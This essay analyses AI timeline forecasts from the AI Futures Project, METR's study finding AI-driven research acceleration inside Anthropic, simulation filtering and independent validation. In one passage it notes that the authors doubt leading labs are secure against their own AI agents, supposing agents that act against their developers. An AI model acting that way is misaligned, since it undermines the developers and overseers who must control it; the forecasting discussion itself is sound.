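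| Published | AC, Kokotajlo | AC, Lifland | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | mid-2032 | 2031 (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | — |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | end of 2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | — | — | 2027 (all authors) |

The last change in the table is larger than it looks because the forecasts are for different milestones. In August, Kokotajlo expected AC in late 2027 and SAR, the harder milestone, about a year later. By November, he and his co-authors expected SAR in 2027.

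*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons for the April change. METR had published its faster trend, and new models had stayed on it. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought AC would require from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. This last change was a judgement about what the measurements mean, so measuring time horizons could not have confirmed it.

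The August revision was smaller and came with the switch to coding uplift as the preferred method. Three revisions in a row moved the dates earlier. If each were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time, so this alone doesn't show that the authors adjust too slowly.

Kokotajlo's December comments are better evidence. He wrote that he had private information and expected his next update to move his dates earlier. A forecaster who expects, on average, to move his dates earlier should move them immediately. He also thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, because companies could not keep scaling up reinforcement learning at the same pace.

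### Grading the scenario

A forecaster can also check a detailed scenario against events long before its final date. Kokotajlo describes his method in the August update. He writes down a concrete sequence of events, waits, and checks whether the world is following roughly the same path. He then estimates how fast it is moving and adjusts the remaining dates to match.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the project's first assessment, put the pace at roughly 65%. At that rate, progress that takes 13 months in the scenario takes 20 months in the world. The figure does not mean that 65% of the predictions came true. To convert it into a date, divide the scenario's timetable by the pace:

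months in the world = months in the scenario / pace

At 65% of the scenario's pace, an event set 20 months into the scenario would happen after 31 months. It would happen after 27 months at 75% and 22 months at 90%. In April the project calculated that AC would arrive in 2028 if the 65% pace continued. In August Lifland and colleagues raised the grade to 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. They calculated that AC would arrive in mid-2027 at a 75% pace.

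The 65% average combines very different results. A post on Second Thoughts objected that, by the project's own estimate, uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The average came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which don't directly show what AI can do in real work. Company revenue was at 80%, and one of the scenario's authors replied that it had since risen above the prediction.

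Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but the scenario's acceleration depends on uplift, so a low score on uplift should count for more than a low score on most other measures. Part of the shortfall existed from the scenario's first day, however, because the project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers at that point. A single pace figure can't distinguish a late start from slow growth, and the two imply different dates.

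The project also changed its list of measures between the two grades. In August it removed expired predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 compute, and it left out the largest Chinese company's compute because there was too little data. It reported that its worst miss was on public concern about AI, though it suspected that the chosen survey question was a poor measure.

Some predictions can't be graded as a percentage. The scenario's section on early 2026 was titled "Coding Automation", which the authors consider accurate. Its section on mid-2026 predicted that the Chinese government would be consolidating the country's AI projects, which apparently hadn't happened. The scenario also predicted that its leading company would be protected against organised criminals and disgruntled staff by then. The authors doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI have reached that level of security, because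 neither is yet secure against its own AI agents.

### METR's study inside Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR released its assessment of Anthropic, which included the data Kokotajlo had wanted. METR found that the company's index was growing at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

METR's staff worked on the study for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark results for unreleased models, training compute by type of work, records of algorithmic efficiency, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

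The unreleased models affect the result. Anthropic's document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of 1.7×, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi points out that someone who saw only public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off step and that the underlying rate hadn't changed. The internal models shared with METR since then make that argument hard to maintain.

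METR had considered a large acceleration unlikely. Past progress depended heavily on growing compute, and further gains get harder, so doubling the pace should take a remarkable increase in some other input. Most of the staff on the project now think the acceleration happened, though they still disagree. They are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

The 80% applies only to the current acceleration. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the index first sped up. AI's contribution has therefore grown during the year, and attributing 80% of the whole year's extra progress to AI would overstate its effect.

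METR's doubts about the index could mean its estimate is too high, but it could also be too low. Some growth rates may have risen again recently, further automation may already be speeding up progress, and the index may not capture gains in real-world impact. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

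Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR submitted about 100 pages, and says the public now has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. The public has to take the 80% largely on trust, though it can check the arithmetic on the index.

### Filtering the simulations

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that METR's findings imply an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7×. Attributing 80% of the extra growth to AI gives about the same answer, 1.7× if the total is 1.9× and 1.8× if the total is 2×. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was under 4% in their most aggressive model forecast, Kokotajlo's.

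The authors' fastest way to use the new figure was to keep the model and its parameter ranges unchanged and discard the simulations that disagreed with METR. This has four steps:

1. Draw a value for every parameter from the August distributions and run the model, many times over.
2. For each run, record how much AI was speeding up overall progress in November 2026.
3. Keep only the runs in which that speed-up matches the 1.7× estimate.
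4. Use the SAR dates in the remaining runs as the new forecast.

Statisticians call this conditioning. It works because the remaining runs share parameter values that allow a large early speed-up, and those values also affect the later dates, so nobody has to choose by hand which parameters to change. The filtered model gives a median SAR date of February 2027.

#### Why a lower figure for May delays the date

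Adding a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress by 1.2× in May 2026, made the forecast slower. In most of the runs that reach 1.7× in November, the speed-up grows more steeply than a rise from 1.2× in May, so this condition removes the runs with the fastest growth.

The table illustrates this with a simplified version, in which the speed-up minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. The 5× target is arbitrary.

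| Speed-up in May 2026 | Speed-up in November 2026 | Doubling time | Reaches 5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 1.7× | 2.1 months | April 2027 |
| 1.2× | 1.7× | 3.3 months | July 2027 |
| 1.4× | 1.7× | 7.4 months | June 2028 |

If most of the runs that pass the first filter resemble the top row, the second filter shifts the forecast to the middle row. A measurement from one month shows how large the speed-up is but not how fast it is growing, and the growth rate determines the date. If the May estimate had been 1.4×, the delay would have been much longer.

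#### How much the filtered forecast can bear

Filtering has a weakness when the evidence is this surprising. Out of 1,000 of Kokotajlo's runs, fewer than 40 reach 1.7×. The new forecast comes entirely from those runs, which combine unusual parameter values that the authors had little reason to think about carefully in August.

It also assumes that the model has the right structure. Suppose someone had given a 10% chance to a structural error that would make a 1.7× speed-up fairly likely, say 30%. The original model gives it 4%. After the observation, the chance of an error becomes

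(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.04) ≈ 45%

The surprise is therefore nearly as good a reason to doubt the model as to change its forecast dates. The authors looked for explanations in both the model's parameters and its structure, but they called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these very unlikely to overturn the main result.

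In the median run that survived the filter, AI already matched the median researcher's taste in September 2026. The preliminary result from P-Zero Research supports this for problems with checkable answers. METR's November tasks are evidence against it, since METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

The authors compared the filtered model with simpler methods:

| Method | SAR date |
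|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered on 1.7× | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's R&D tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, if software progress can sustain its own acceleration | some time in 2027 |
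| Extending staff's self-reported labour uplift | mid-2028 |

The simpler methods mostly ignore any further speed-up from automation, which would make their forecasts too slow, while self-reports may exaggerate uplift and make the last method's forecast too fast. All six methods rely on recent data from the same company or on the same theory of self-improvement, so they aren't independent confirmations. All the authors still expect SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

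If the 1.7× figure is right, AI is speeding up progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule. The old model's treatment of early speed-ups, which the December revision scaled back, would then be more accurate than the revised model's. This suggests that the revision, which corrected the bug and added the missing penalty, left out some other source of acceleration. It doesn't vindicate the curve titotal criticised, because a model can produce a good number through errors that partly cancel.

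### Was it AI, or more of everything?

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a rival explanation, that Anthropic's progress sped up because its spending and other research inputs grew. METR's finding on training compute rules out only part of that explanation, because a company can also buy more chips for experiments, hire more researchers and pay for better training data.

Cotra's calculation requires software to improve at least 2.5 times as fast as before. Under Kwa's equations, using the middle of his ranges, experiment compute alone could achieve this if it were about 3.8 times what the old pace required. That is a large increase for one year, though not impossible for a company whose total compute spending was already growing fourfold. Extra staff alone could not plausibly achieve it, because labour matters much less in his model.

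The two explanations also overlap. When Anthropic spends more on running AI agents, the extra research counts as AI's contribution, even though the spending caused part of it. This matters for extrapolation because if most of the gain came from better AI, each new model should add more, but if it came from running many more copies, the gain will slow when spending does. METR saw the company's figures for agent spending, so it may have been able to separate the two, but the public version doesn't contain enough information for readers to do the same.

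How much the result surprised people depended on what they had read. According to Zvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15× to 1.3× in 2026, while Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 5.5 had reported at least 1.5× six weeks before METR's study came out. Kokotajlo had partly deferred to Greenblatt when he set his August parameters.

### Anthropic's reply

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, at length. He says that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up the company's research, though it is hard to say by how much. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but he thinks revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap and increase the risks that concern METR.

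That is a reasonable argument for withholding technical methods, but it is less convincing for summary figures, as the company's earlier disclosures show. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and considered a figure above two plausible, although it thought its estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

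McCandlish promised another report within weeks, with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and of where it stands against its safety policy. Based on METR's study, Cotra thinks the company has already crossed that policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic's analysis would be most useful if it included the index scores and dates for the unreleased models, so that outsiders could fit the trend themselves.

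### Who should check the forecasters

In a review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues call for the kind of independent validation that climate models get. Climate researchers run the same emissions scenarios through many models and compare the results, so they can often tell which assumption caused a disagreement.

The AI Futures Project's record supports the proposal. The project publishes its model and keeps dated copies of its forecasts, so anyone can check that it gave the November result a probability under 4%. But the model's first serious outside review came two months after release, when the scenario was already widely known, and from a writer working on his own initiative. Until December, the model had no penalty for ideas getting harder to find. A reviewer commissioned before publication could have quickly tested what happens to software growth under a constant speed-up.

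Validators would also need to be somewhat independent of the people whose work they check. In its November post, the project calls for an industry-wide pause, so the people who choose the parameters also use the output to argue for a policy. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it depends on them for access and free use of their models. These facts don't show that the estimates are biased, but they are reasons for someone else to repeat the work.

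Some of that work needs no confidential data. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3× or 3×. If AI caused 80% of the extra growth, AI alone would account for an acceleration of about 1.2× or 2.6×. An outside group could filter the public model on each value and report the two sets of dates. The lower value would mean that AI was helping no more in November than the May estimate implied, which would remove most of the case for moving SAR into 2027.
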